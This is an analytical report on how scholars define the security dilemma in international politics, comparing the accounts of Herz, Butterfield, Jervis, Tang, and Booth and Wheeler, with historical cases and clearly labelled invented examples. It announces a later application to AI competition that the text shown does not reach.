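# What Counts as a Security Dilemma, and Whether AI Competition Does

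## The security dilemma and why its definition matters

In its loosest sense, a security dilemma is a situation in international politics in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe. The second state then arms or looks for allies, the first takes this as proof of danger, and the two drift towards an arms race or a war, even though both may have wanted only safety. John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term in 1950. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem at about the same time, and Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, worked out in the 1970s what makes it milder or worse.

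Scholars still disagree about which rivalries count as security dilemmas. This matters in practice because a government that believes it is in a security dilemma has reason to calm its rival, while one that believes it faces an aggressor has reason to do almost the opposite.

### One shield, two readings

One state's defences can look threatening to another, as American missile defence did to China. The George W. Bush administration argued that interceptors would protect the US homeland against a limited missile attack from a "rogue state", above all Iran or North Korea. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Chinese planners worried that the United States might strike China's nuclear forces first and rely on the interceptors to stop whatever China had left to fire back.

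To illustrate the fear with invented numbers, suppose a state has 100 missiles and its rival can intercept ten. Against a full salvo, the interceptors are nearly worthless. But if the rival first destroys 90 of the missiles on the ground, the same interceptors could stop the entire retaliation. A shield much too weak to stop a full attack may therefore still make striking first attractive to the rival.

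Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had already noticed this inversion. Between states that deter each other with nuclear weapons, he wrote, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". Each side refrains from attack because the other could destroy its cities in return, so a state that protects its own population can threaten the other more freely. This reasoning lay behind the superpowers' agreement to limit missile defences. It also explains why some arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities but accepted them around missile silos, where they protect only the ability to retaliate.

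China tested an anti-satellite weapon in early 2007. As Booth and Wheeler note, Beijing could easily defend the test as a response to American plans. The test did nothing to ease suspicion in Washington about China's aims in space. The exchange would have looked much the same whether or not either government had worse motives.

### Anarchy, uncertainty and weapons with two uses

In this field, anarchy means that no authority above the rivals can protect them or enforce their promises. It does not mean chaos. Jervis compares this with life inside a state, where a nervous householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without threatening anyone but criminals. States have fewer such harmless measures, and no police to call if they misjudge a neighbour.

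Governments also cannot be sure what others intend, and even a correct judgment can become outdated, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Chinese officials might have trusted one American administration completely and still wondered what a later one would do with the interceptors.

Intentions are harder to guess because the same weapon can be used for attack and defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis's best example is the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the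 German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right, because the German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but they overlooked that their own fleet already threatened German colonies and trade.

### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

Herz argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that the dilemma arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher unity over them. Each must fear attack or domination, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others, who then "prepare for the worst". This can begin without anyone misjudging anyone else. The historian Butterfield argued in his lecture *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that many wars have behind them a "terrible predicament" in which two parties, each half right, work at cross-purposes.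 He traced this to a fear that neither side can see in the other, because people who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot imagine that anyone finds them frightening. According to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome this mutual suspicion, while Herz thought adversaries could come to recognise each other's fear.

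Secretary of State Dean Acheson's testimony at a 1949 Senate hearing is a clear example of the blindness Butterfield described. Acheson assured senators that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, and he referred any state that complained to the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that logic, a Soviet objection could only be a sign of aggressive plans. Jervis, who quotes the exchange, sees two failures of empathy in such reasoning. The state does not see that its arms alarm others, and so it mistakes their alarm for malice.

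Jervis's own definition is hard to pin down. He introduces the security dilemma by observing that "many of the means" by which a state seeks security "decrease the security of others". A page later, he writes that "one state's gain in security often inadvertently threatens others". When he turns to weapons, he drops "many" and "often". The central point is now that "an increase in one state's security decreases the security of others", and he sets out to find the conditions under which this holds.

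These are different claims. The first is about means, and an aggressor's means would fit it too. The word "inadvertently" in the second excludes a state that intends to threaten. The third is about results, and treats the dilemma as something that may or may not occur. Elsewhere Jervis writes that a Soviet effort to regain a real defence against nuclear attack would create a severe security dilemma "even if not inspired by aggressive designs", which seems to allow a dilemma where such designs do exist. These differences do little harm to his argument, because he is asking when states content with the status quo can cooperate, and any of the versions works for that question. They matter to anyone using the term to distinguish kinds of rivalry, which is why Shiping Tang, a scholar of international relations, later distilled a single strict definition from the three founders' work.

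### What makes a dilemma mild or severe

Jervis is much clearer about what makes a security dilemma more or less severe. He names two main influences, and the first is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

Part of this is a matter of money: how much must a state spend on defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces? Suppose the answer is 50 cents. One side spends $100 million on arms that alarm its neighbour, the neighbour restores its safety for $50 million, the first side answers that with $25 million, and the reactions die away after about $200 million in all. Now suppose it takes two dollars. The replies run 100, 200, 400, 800, and nothing in the arithmetic stops them. (The figures are invented; the logic is Jervis's.)

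The other part is timing, meaning whether a state does better, with the forces it already has, to strike first or to absorb a blow. If striking first is better, a frightened government may attack in a crisis because it expects the other to. Jervis's example is 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European governments that offence had the advantage, so they formed alliances in advance, kept arms budgets high and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Governments had acted on a mistaken belief about the balance, so judging how severe a dilemma was requires looking at what leaders thought as well as what their weapons could do.

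The second influence is distinguishability, meaning whether the forces that protect a state also equip it to attack. A country with a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them can defend its own territory but cannot invade another's. Where states can choose such purely defensive forces, peaceful states can identify one another by what they buy, get warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons, and see which weapons to ban. In practice, defences can also support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, and Nazi Germany wanted forts on its western border partly to stop France from coming to the aid of central Europe.

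Jervis combines the two influences into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Peaceful states must act like aggressors; arms races and first strikes are likely. Europe before 1914 comes close. | A security dilemma exists, but rivals can often find compatible policies. Most of history comes closest to this. |
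| **Postures differ visibly** | No security dilemma, though aggression remains possible and states must watch for warning signs. | Doubly stable. Europe could have had this before 1914, had its leaders understood the available technology. |

In the lower left-hand cell, states may still attack and conquer one another, yet Jervis says there is no security dilemma, because a state can defend itself without threatening anyone. A rivalry can therefore be very dangerous without being a security dilemma. Jervis presents distinguishability as an influence on how strongly the dilemma operates, but in this cell it removes the dilemma entirely. This makes it hard to say whether distinguishability determines how severe the dilemma is or whether there is one at all.

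### Where the definitions part

Definitions of the security dilemma differ on whether both sides must be harmless. The everyday version does not require it. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes arms, alerts and alliances that make other states less secure and lead them to respond in kind, and this could be true of a would-be conqueror and his neighbours. Butterfield did not require innocence either, since he took for granted "the ordinary amount of cupidity and wilfulness in human beings". Tang, however, counts a rivalry as a security dilemma only if neither side means harm.

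Writers also differ over what sort of thing a security dilemma is. For Herz it is a situation that people can be in without knowing it. Booth and Wheeler take the word "dilemma" literally, as a hard choice facing leaders who must decide what a rival's arms are for and then how to respond. In their view, once leaders conclude that the other state is a definite threat, even mistakenly, the security dilemma is over and they face what Booth and Wheeler call a strategic challenge. In Herz's view, leaders who made that mistake would still be in a security dilemma. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who works with formal models, treats the problem as a game whose outcome depends on how much the players trust each other.

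The remaining dispute is over how widely the dilemma applies. Herz wrote that it has arisen wherever anarchic society has existed. Jervis thought it was acute for Austria after the Napoleonic Wars but not for Britain, although both lived under the same anarchy. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could protect itself only by threatening or harming others, while Britain, behind the Channel, could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* describes the underlying disagreement between two schools of realism. Offensive realists hold that states cannot know one another's motives and intentions. Defensive realists answer that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. If the offensive realists are right, even two peaceful states have no reliable way out of a rivalry.

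### What hangs on the label

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, divides adversaries into greedy and insecure states. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state. For China and Russia, this would mean that the United States should strengthen its military advantages, communicate its resolve and try to weaken both countries economically and politically. If the adversary is insecure, the same policies give it more to fear.

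Reassurance can also fail, when the other state is an aggressor. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, were ready to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but it "helped destroy Europe". France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when its demand for a high degree of security risked setting off a spiral of hostility. The British case suggests that governments need more than sensitivity to the security dilemma, since that sensitivity helped mislead British leaders.

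A state can sometimes avoid choosing between deterring an aggressor and reassuring other states. If defensive forces are effective and recognisably defensive, it can buy enough of them to stop an attack without frightening anyone else. Otherwise it must choose, because, as *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues, a state that wants to demonstrate peaceful motives must often make itself more vulnerable to attack. Judging a rival's intent correctly matters most in these cases, but they are also the ones in which its arms give the least evidence of that intent.

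Relations between Russia and the United States show how hard it can be to diagnose a security dilemma. *A Crisis of Diverging Perspectives* (2020) reports that one camp of experts sees an aggressive, imperialistic Russia returning to its old behavior under Putin, while another blames Washington's careless use of its power after the Cold War. The article argues that much of the relationship is a security dilemma. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, little more than a year later, made the first camp's view easier to defend. But the invasion does not settle the question by itself, because states also attack out of fear. Jervis describes revolutionary France going on the offensive in 1799 to protect what it already had.

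In *The cycle of insecurity*, Mitchell (2019) argues that disputes over definition have obscured the security dilemma's main insight. He proposes using it as a model of the cycle of insecurity he considers inherent in all conflict, and applies it to Northern Ireland. This broad use may well suit a mediator, who wants to know how each side's fear feeds the other's. But a government deciding whether to arm itself or reassure a rival needs a term that fits some rivalries and excludes others.

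This report begins with Tang's test because it sets the strictest condition on motives. Booth and Wheeler's test comes second, since leaders usually have to act before anyone can establish what the motives were, and Kydd's, which treats leaders' uncertainty about motives as a probability, comes third. The report applies the tests first to disputed historical rivalries, because the archives allow some check on the verdicts. It then applies them to competition over artificial intelligence between the United States and China, and finally to rivals inside a single state, including AI companies.

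## Testing a rivalry against Tang's strict definition

Shiping Tang set out his strict definition in "The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis" (*Security Studies*, 2009). He calls it the BHJ formulation, after Butterfield, Herz and Jervis. In outline, two states live under anarchy and neither intends to threaten the other. Neither can be sure of the other's present or future intentions, so each fears that the other is a predator or may become one. Both believe that power brings security, so both arm, and each responds to the other's arming with alarm and more arms.

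### Eight aspects, three of them essential

Tang divides this account into eight aspects, which de Jonge (2019), in *On Unintended Consequences*, a Leiden University thesis that tries the definition out on two rivalries, gives in this order:

1. Anarchy is the ultimate source of the dilemma.
2. Under anarchy, states cannot be certain of one another's intentions, so they fear one another.
3. Fearful states accumulate power to defend themselves, and this power always includes some ability to attack.
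4. The dilemma arises unintentionally, between two states that do not mean to threaten each other.
5. It reinforces itself, which can worsen relations and start an arms race.
6. It can make efforts at security self-defeating, so that a state has more power and less security.
7. It can lead to unnecessary or avoidable wars.
8. Material and psychological factors make it milder or more severe.

Tang considers only three of these essential: anarchy, the absence of malign intentions on both sides, and some accumulation of power that includes offensive capability. He does not list uncertainty and fear separately because he thinks they follow from anarchy. Arms races, self-defeating policies and wars are possible results of a dilemma, but they are poor evidence for one because an aggressor and its victim can also produce all of them. If the definition required them, nobody could identify a dilemma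 until it had done its damage. The factors in the eighth aspect, such as geography, technology and misperception, are regulators, which affect how severe a dilemma is but do not create it. For example, a mountain range between two frightened states makes their dilemma milder.

Tang treats intentions as the deciding check among the three essentials. The other two rarely exclude a rivalry, since all sovereign states live under anarchy and almost every state with an army could do some harm with it beyond its borders.

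In a follow-up article, *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, Tang (2010) separates intentions from motives. A motive is a preference about goals, and an intention is a preference about how to reach them. Suppose two states both want a secure supply of water. One builds a reservoir, and the other prepares to seize the headwaters across its border. They share a motive, but only the second has malign intentions. Tang assumes that all states want power. A state is malign, in his sense, if it seeks power by intentionally threatening others.

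Tang calls a state that intentionally threatens others an offensive realist state and one that does not a defensive realist state. The names come from the two schools of realism but describe how states behave, so a state can be defensive realist even if its government holds no theory. They can still cause confusion. De Jonge, for instance, partly defines defensive realist states as those that avoid gathering too much power because they expect other states to band together and punish them. A patient aggressor might hold back for the same reason. Under Tang's definition, a cautious state is not benign if it still intends to threaten its neighbour when the time is right.

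### From anarchy to war

Tang connects the aspects in a causal chain. Anarchy leaves states uncertain about one another's intentions, and the uncertainty makes them afraid. Fear leads them to protect themselves by competing for power, which activates the dilemma. An active dilemma can become a spiral, a self-reinforcing decline in relations that can end in war.

None of these steps is automatic. Tang describes anarchy as a permissive condition, meaning that it allows a dilemma to arise but does not directly cause one. Uncertainty and fear are also different, although Tang puts them together in his diagram because they are so closely linked. A government can be quite unsure of a distant state's intentions without fearing that state, because it could not hurt the government's country.

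Seeking power out of fear can also do less harm than the chain suggests. Tang points out that only some self-help measures are self-defeating in a security dilemma, and that others do make a state safer. A government in a dilemma can therefore still usefully work out which measures will protect it without provoking a response that cancels the gain.

Tang's seventh aspect is that a security dilemma can lead to war, yet in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* he also holds that a genuine dilemma generally does not. The two claims are consistent because a dilemma that leads to war usually turns into a different kind of rivalry first. A frightened state decides that it can be safe only at the other's expense and begins to plan accordingly. It now has malign intentions, so the rivalry no longer meets the definition of a security dilemma.

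### Structural but conditional

Tang holds that the security dilemma is structural in origin, because it arises from the absence of any authority above states and nobody sets out to create it. He also holds that it is conditional, because anarchy is always present but a dilemma also requires two states without malign intentions and some competition in arms. Two states can therefore live under anarchy without being in a security dilemma, and two that are in one may be able to get out.

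Tang disagrees with offensive realists, who think anarchy pushes all states to seek power at one another's expense. If they are right, every serious rivalry is between two states with malign intentions. No rivalry would then meet Tang's definition, which requires two states that frighten each other though neither intends harm.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes, almost directly against Tang, that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. He bases this on a theory of how anarchy constrains states, which he checks against great-power relations from 1871 to 1990. He and Tang disagree partly over the definition of a security dilemma. Rosato's period includes Nazi Germany and its victims, and Tang would not count such a pair as being in a security dilemma, however frightened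 the victims were. They also disagree about how states behave. Tang thinks two harmless great powers can sometimes ease their rivalry, while Rosato's argument implies that they will nearly always go on competing. If Rosato is right, finding out whether a rival is harmless would be less useful than Tang supposes, since the competition would continue either way.

### A checklist and an invented pair

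Tang's definition can be applied in the four steps below. Intentions come last because outsiders can usually see arms and institutions but have to infer intentions.

1. Choose the pair and the period. Tang limits his discussion to two states at a time because a third party makes the problem more complex. The period matters because the answer can change from one year to the next.
2. Ask whether any authority above the two could protect them or enforce their promises. If one could, there is no security dilemma.
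3. Ask whether both are building up forces, at least partly from fear of each other, that could also attack. If they are not, any dilemma is dormant.
4. Ask whether either side intends to threaten the other's security. If neither does, the rivalry is a security dilemma. If one does, Tang calls it an expansionist threat. If both do, he calls it a deadlock.

The third step mentions fear because Tang's three essentials alone would put Britain and France in an active security dilemma, though neither government would see it that way. Both countries have nuclear weapons, no authority stands above them, and neither has malign intentions toward the other. In Tang's full account, states accumulate power because they fear each other, so it is reasonable to read that fear into the essential condition about accumulating power.

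Arvenia and Belmark are two invented neighbours whose border runs through hills with two passes. No alliance or court binds them. In year one, each has 60,000 troops, mostly in barracks far from the border, and neither has any plans against the other. They pass the second step of the checklist and would pass the fourth, but the dilemma is dormant because neither is arming against the other.

In year three, Arvenia's planners notice that Belmark's army could get through the passes in two days, while their own reserves would need five to reach them. They station two armoured divisions near the border and buy rocket launchers that could stop a column in the hills. The launchers have a range of 80 kilometres, so they can also hit Belmark's main railway junction, 50 kilometres away. Belmark buys launchers of its own and moves up two divisions. Both governments have acted out of fear, neither wants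 anything that belongs to the other, and each can now do the other more harm. All the conditions hold, so the dilemma is active.

By year six, both states have doubled their military budgets and put six divisions on the border. Warning time has fallen from days to hours. The cabinet papers on both sides still contain no plan to take anything. This is a deep security dilemma because both states have much more military power but are less safe than when they began.

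In year eight, Belmark's cabinet decides that the country will never be safe while Arvenia holds the far side of the passes, and it sets a date for seizing them. Belmark's goal is still to be safe, as it was in year one, but its strategy has changed from defensive to offensive. In Tang's terms, this is enough to make it an offensive realist state. The security dilemma has ended, and Arvenia now faces an expansionist threat. If Arvenia's leaders then decide that they can be safe only by breaking Belmark up, the two states are in deadlock.

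Suppose instead that Belmark had wanted the passes since year one and was waiting until it was strong enough to take them. The troop movements, budgets and official speeches could be the same. Yet Arvenia would have faced an expansionist threat that it was slow to recognise, and never a security dilemma. The right policy would also have been different, because pulling the launchers back in year four might have prevented a war with a frightened Belmark but would have helped a predatory one prepare its attack.

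### Why a spiral is not enough

In both versions of the story, relations get steadily worse and each side's moves provoke the other's, so both are spirals. Under Tang's definition, only the first is also a security dilemma, and only until year eight. Tang's own example is the early Cold War, from about 1944 to 1948. He calls it a classic spiral because relations between the Soviet Union and the United States steadily deteriorated, but says it was not a security dilemma because the Soviet Union under Stalin was a malign state.

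Other writers had linked spirals to the security dilemma. Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* presents the dilemma as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model. Glaser had reason to do so because Jervis's model concerned states that were seeking only security. Tang uses "spiral" more broadly, for worsening relations between any two states, so he finds the link misleading. Someone who hears that spirals rest on the security dilemma may see two governments arming in response to each other and conclude that both must want only security.

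The broader use of "spiral" seems better for diagnosis. Observers usually notice the arms race and the angry speeches before they know anything reliable about intentions, so it helps to have a word that describes what they have seen without implying a motive. But knowing that a rivalry is a spiral in this broader sense does very little to help a government decide what to do.

### Labels Tang rejects

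Since Tang requires both sides to be free of malign intentions, he rejects several kinds of security dilemma that other scholars have proposed. Jack Snyder, writing in 1985 about the origins of the First World War, described an imperialist's dilemma, in which one of the two states wants to expand. Tang replies that this is a malign state facing a benign one, and that Snyder was wrong to call it a security dilemma. Nicholas Wheeler and Ken Booth proposed in 1992 that a security dilemma could be deliberate, with one state knowingly making another insecure. Alan Collins, who has studied the security dilemma in Southeast Asia, used the term "state-induced" for cases in which a state protects itself by keeping others insecure.

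For Tang, these last two labels come close to being contradictions. If a security dilemma is unintentional and has its origin in anarchy, a state cannot create one on purpose. (He also accuses Booth and Wheeler's 2008 book on the subject of serious misunderstandings.)

The labels do mark a real difference. A regional power might want none of its neighbours' land and still work to keep them weak, because it feels safe only when they cannot hurt it. Most people would hesitate to class such a state with a conqueror, but Tang does, because he asks only whether a state intends to threaten others, whatever its reasons. This makes his categories cleaner, but it hides a difference that could matter to the neighbours. They might be able to calm a nervous regional power by offering it guarantees, but they would be unwise to expect guarantees to satisfy a conqueror.

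### Six errors

Tang's objections to the way others use the term fall into six groups:

- Leaving intentions out of the definition. According to Tang, Paul Roe, who applied the concept to the wars in the former Yugoslavia, did this from 2001. Tang thinks a 1999 chapter by Snyder and Jervis had encouraged him, so one of the three founders was himself stretching the concept by then.
- Treating every spiral as a security dilemma.
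- Confusing motives with intentions. Tang blames pairs of terms such as "status quo" and "revisionist", or "security-seeking" and "power-seeking", for much of the trouble, because they do not separate states that threaten others from states that do not. He accuses James Fearon, a leading theorist of the causes of war, of confusing the two as well.
- Inferring a dilemma from a bad result. Policies of deterrence often backfire, and Hitler wanted to win the Second World War and lost it. An unintended or self-defeating outcome can happen to anyone, including an aggressor.
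- Mistaking a regulator for a cause. Stuart Kaufman, another student of ethnic war, argued that belligerent leaders and hostile populations can create a security dilemma. Tang answers that hostility can aggravate one, but that if the leaders on either side genuinely hate the other group, there is no dilemma to aggravate.
- Treating anarchy as sufficient, when it only makes a dilemma possible.

In most of these, a writer has identified a security dilemma without establishing that neither side meant harm. The fifth is different. Tang thinks William Rose, who wrote on ethnic conflict, was wrong to treat theories about the offence-defence balance as part of the theory of the security dilemma, and he calls the balance itself a "theoretical hoax". Yet for Jervis the balance was one of the two main things that made a dilemma severe or mild. The definition that bears Jervis's initial therefore leaves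 out much of his account of when the problem is dangerous. A reader can accept Tang's test for whether a dilemma exists and still use Jervis to judge how bad it is, since the two questions are independent.

### How well the definition works

Some people will think the test excludes too much. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin remembers reading an article by Jervis on the Cold War several times before realising that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused it. Gavin was stunned, and when they met he asked, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" The question is a fair one for Tang as well, because if the most famous rivalry of the last century does not qualify even in its opening years, the category may contain few important cases.

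That would not make the definition wrong. De Jonge chose the Cold War as the case most likely to fit Tang's account, because prominent scholars had cited it as a prime example, and reasoned that the account could be discarded if it did not apply there. But Tang says that the early Cold War was not a security dilemma. A definition can be sound even if a well-known case falls outside it, just as a definition of murder can be sound even if a famous death turns out to have been an accident. A definition fails if it groups together things that ought to be apart, or if people cannot apply it.

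One difficulty in applying Tang's definition is deciding what counts as intentionally threatening another state's security. A government that keeps nuclear missiles pointed at a rival's cities is threatening it on purpose, even if it would fire them only in response to an attack. Read literally, the definition would make every nuclear power that practises deterrence malign, so no two of them could be in a security dilemma with each other. The sensible reading is that a threat is malign only when it goes beyond responding to an attack. That still leaves difficult cases, such as a state that plans to strike first if it believes an attack is coming.

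Tang rejects the idea of "security-driven" or "defensive" expansion because he thinks a state that expands shows malign intentions, whatever it hoped to gain. Accepting the idea, he argues, would erase the difference between malign and benign states. On this view, revolutionary France, which Jervis describes attacking in 1799 to protect what it already had, was an aggressor. Glaser, who separates greedy states from insecure ones, would ask whether France attacked out of fear. His distinction is often more useful for choosing a policy, because a frightened state that is planning an attack may still call it off if its fear subsides. There may therefore be a reason to reassure it even at that late stage, which someone using only Tang's labels might miss.

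The same rule also makes it too easy to defend Tang's claim that genuine security dilemmas generally do not lead to war. A state that decides to attack out of fear is no longer a defensive realist state, so the dilemma ends before the war begins. The definition therefore excludes most wars that grow out of mutual fear, leaving only accidental wars and wars in which each side sincerely believes it is only responding to the other. So the claim is weaker evidence about the danger of mutual fear than it appears to be, and it is not a good reason to relax about a rivalry that has passed the test.

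Tang admits a grey area between a deep dilemma and a spiral with a malign state in it. In the invented example, Belmark's cabinet changes its mind at a single meeting, but real governments rarely change so abruptly. The foreign ministry may oppose an army plan to seize the passes, and a prime minister may approve preparations while hoping never to use them. For months the state may have no definite intention, because its leaders have not agreed on one.

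The boundary between a security dilemma and an expansionist threat is vague, but vague boundaries do not usually ruin a concept. Historians can say that a rivalry was a security dilemma at one date and an expansionist threat several years later, and leave the interval open. The vagueness is a greater problem for a government, because the grey area covers the period in which the rival is close to choosing war. The definition is least helpful in this period, when the cases for reassurance and deterrence are both strongest and a mistake would do the most harm. A government can still use the definition to decide what to look for, which is a change in the rival's plans and not merely another increase in its budget.

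### Later uses of the term

Scholars have continued to use the term in other ways since Tang's article. Van Rythoven (2020), in *The Securitization Dilemma*, rebuilds the concept around choice, uncertainty and tragedy, and describes it as a "logic of self-limitation". Van Rythoven's aim was to correct the neglect of uncertainty and perverse consequences in constructivist studies of security, which examine how ideas and language shape what people treat as a threat. Mitchell includes an escalating and self-perpetuating dynamic as one of the three parts of his framework, but Tang would count it as a consequence of a security dilemma.

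The Strategist's *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* extends the term to a government's fear for its own rule. The Chinese Communist Party defines state security broadly, to include keeping its ideology dominant, so American policies and even the activities of civil society groups, which look harmless from the United States, have apparently strengthened its belief that Washington is hostile. The article describes a real way fear can grow without either side noticing what it is doing. The case would still be hard to fit to Tang's checklist, because a civil society programme gives the United States no obvious offensive capability, and the two governments disagree about whether Washington intends to weaken the Party's rule.

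These writers gain something by relaxing the definition, but they can no longer rule out a security dilemma because one side is an aggressor. For a government choosing a policy, being able to make that distinction is the best reason to keep Tang's version.

### When intentions are hidden

Tang's strict definition is worth keeping only if someone can apply it. De Jonge's second case was the tension between China and Japan, which he chose as the one least likely to fit, partly because Japan's constitution renounces war. To judge intentions, he looked for the kind of evidence historians use, such as diaries, archives, diplomatic cables and interviews. Such evidence is plentiful for the Cold War, but most of it is secret when a rivalry is still under way. He concluded that Tang's account has great explanatory power but cannot adequately assess current conflicts, because some of what it requires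 is "simply unknowable".

Discussing leaders who may privately hate another group, Tang grants that it is difficult to know at the time what a leader really thinks, but he calls this "a totally different issue" from whether a dilemma exists. He is right that the questions are separate, since a dilemma can exist whether or not anyone can detect it. But governments still have to decide how to act, and for them the difficulty of knowing is most of the problem. Tang suggests watching how a state treats other countries and how it responds to conciliatory signals, though either method can mislead.

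In a current rivalry, then, an analyst usually cannot complete the last step of the checklist. The analyst can establish that no authority stands above the two sides and that both are arming out of fear. That leaves a security dilemma, an expansionist threat or a deadlock, and the analyst can say what evidence about intentions would favour each. Leaders often have to choose whether to arm or to reassure while all three are still possible.

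## Booth and Wheeler: the dilemmas of interpretation and response

Tang's test leaves a government having to act before it knows what its rival intends. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, two British security scholars, made that predicament the subject of a book (Booth and Wheeler 2008) and reprinted its definitions in a textbook chapter. They define a dilemma as a forced choice between two propositions, either of which a sensible person could accept. Leaders in a security dilemma face two such choices.

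The dilemma of interpretation arises when another state acquires weapons or changes its military posture. Leaders must decide whether it only wants to protect itself or wants to change the status quo to its advantage. They then face the dilemma of response, which is whether to deter the other state by signalling that they will react in kind or to try to reassure it. Confronting a state that was only frightened creates hostility that neither side wanted, while trusting a hostile state exposes them to coercion.

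Tang asks what both sides intend, while Booth and Wheeler ask what one side's leaders can reasonably believe and what they can safely do about it. This implies, though they do not say so explicitly, that a rivalry can be a security dilemma for one government and not for the other. Their definition covers non-state actors, such as the ethnic groups in the Balkan wars of the early 1990s, but not dangers that nobody intends, such as pandemics.

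### Why leaders cannot be sure

Governments can never be completely certain about the present or future motives and intentions of those able to harm them. Booth and Wheeler call this "unresolvable uncertainty" and trace it mainly to the ambiguous symbolism of weapons and the other minds problem.

The ambiguous symbolism of weapons is the difficulty of telling offensive arms from defensive ones. Even a shield can help an attacker, because it protects a soldier who is using a sword. Leaders therefore learn little from judging weapons one at a time, and have to consider how a rival might use its forces together. Civilian technology can be ambiguous too. Iran's nuclear power programme, for example, raised fears that the country would build a bomb. Jervis thought that the difficulty varied with technology and geography and could disappear in some conditions, but Booth and Wheeler treat it as close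 to permanent.

The other minds problem, a term from philosophy, is that nobody can fully know another person's mind. Leaders can understand their counterparts to some degree, but planners want far more confidence than they can usually get, because a misjudgement about security can waste money, damage a country's prestige or end in defeat and occupation. Cultural differences make the problem worse, and so do governments when they keep secrets or deceive one another.

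Because the future is also uncertain, planners have often concluded that they should never rely on hopeful forecasts. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Tony Blair argued similarly in December 2006, when he proposed that Britain keep nuclear weapons for at least another 50 years because "the one certain thing about our world today is uncertainty". Booth and Wheeler point out that he was speaking for one of the most territorially secure states in the world. His argument would have applied equally in any year. Uncertainty alone can justify almost any weapon, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to arm.

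### Beijing's decision about missile defence

The American missile defence plans of the Bush years show how the two levels work. At the level of interpretation, Beijing could accept that the interceptors were meant to defend against Iran or North Korea, or conclude that they were part of a first-strike plan that would let the United States control how far any future crisis escalated. The interceptors would serve either purpose, and Washington would have had reason to offer the same assurances in both cases.

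Beijing could respond by deterring or reassuring. In the invented example used earlier, a first strike destroys 90 of China's 100 missiles and interceptors stop the other 10. To deter, China could build 100 more missiles. If the United States could still destroy nine in ten, 20 would survive a first strike and 10 would get past the interceptors, so China could retaliate again. But the United States could cancel the gain by buying 10 more interceptors. To reassure, China could instead hold its arsenal at 100 and propose limits on both sides' forces.

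| | China builds more missiles | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The shield is for a limited attack** | Washington sees an alarming build-up. Both sides may spend more and be less safe. | Relations may ease, and China saves the money. |
| **The shield is part of a first-strike plan** | China keeps its ability to retaliate. | Washington can threaten China in a crisis with little fear of retaliation. |

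To a planner, building missiles unnecessarily looks like the smaller mistake. It wastes money and loses goodwill, while wrongly holding back could leave the country defenceless in a crisis, for example over Taiwan. Building therefore seems safer each time the question comes up. But if both governments reason this way year after year, these smaller mistakes can together create a dangerous rivalry.

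Washington had its own dilemma of interpretation about China's activities in space, because peaceful and military space technology are hard to tell apart. The analysts Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, wrote in 2006 that "there is nothing China can do to convince American worst-case analysts" that its space technology could have no military use against the United States. If they were right, China could reassure only Americans who did not insist on planning for the worst case.

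### When the dilemma ends

Booth and Wheeler say that once leaders conclude, rightly or wrongly, that another state is a definite threat, they face a strategic challenge instead of a security dilemma. If Beijing had been certain that the interceptors were for a first strike, it would still have had to decide how many missiles to build and where to put them, but it would no longer have been wondering what the Americans wanted.

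This cut-off makes it unclear when the dilemma of response arises. That dilemma is supposed to begin once leaders have settled the dilemma of interpretation. But leaders who are sure that a rival is hostile have already left the security dilemma, and leaders who are sure it is harmless have little reason to deter it. The choice between deterring and reassuring is hard mainly for leaders who have formed a view but still doubt it. Booth and Wheeler partly recognise this when they add that rational interpretation must be continuous. Their example is the British government of the mid-1930s, which had to respond to German rearmament while still unsure about the Nazi regime.

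Interpretation and response therefore make more sense as a cycle than as a sequence. A government makes a provisional judgement, acts on it, watches how the rival reacts and judges again. Beijing might have accepted the American explanation for the time being, built a few extra missiles and watched whether the number of interceptors grew beyond what defence against North Korea required.

An analyst applying this definition would look at the government that has to decide. The analyst would check whether its intelligence estimates include both readings as serious possibilities, whether its officials disagree about what the rival wants, and whether its policy leaves room for either answer. This definition has a practical advantage over Tang's test because officials can often answer these questions at the time, whereas Tang's test may have to wait for the rival's archives.

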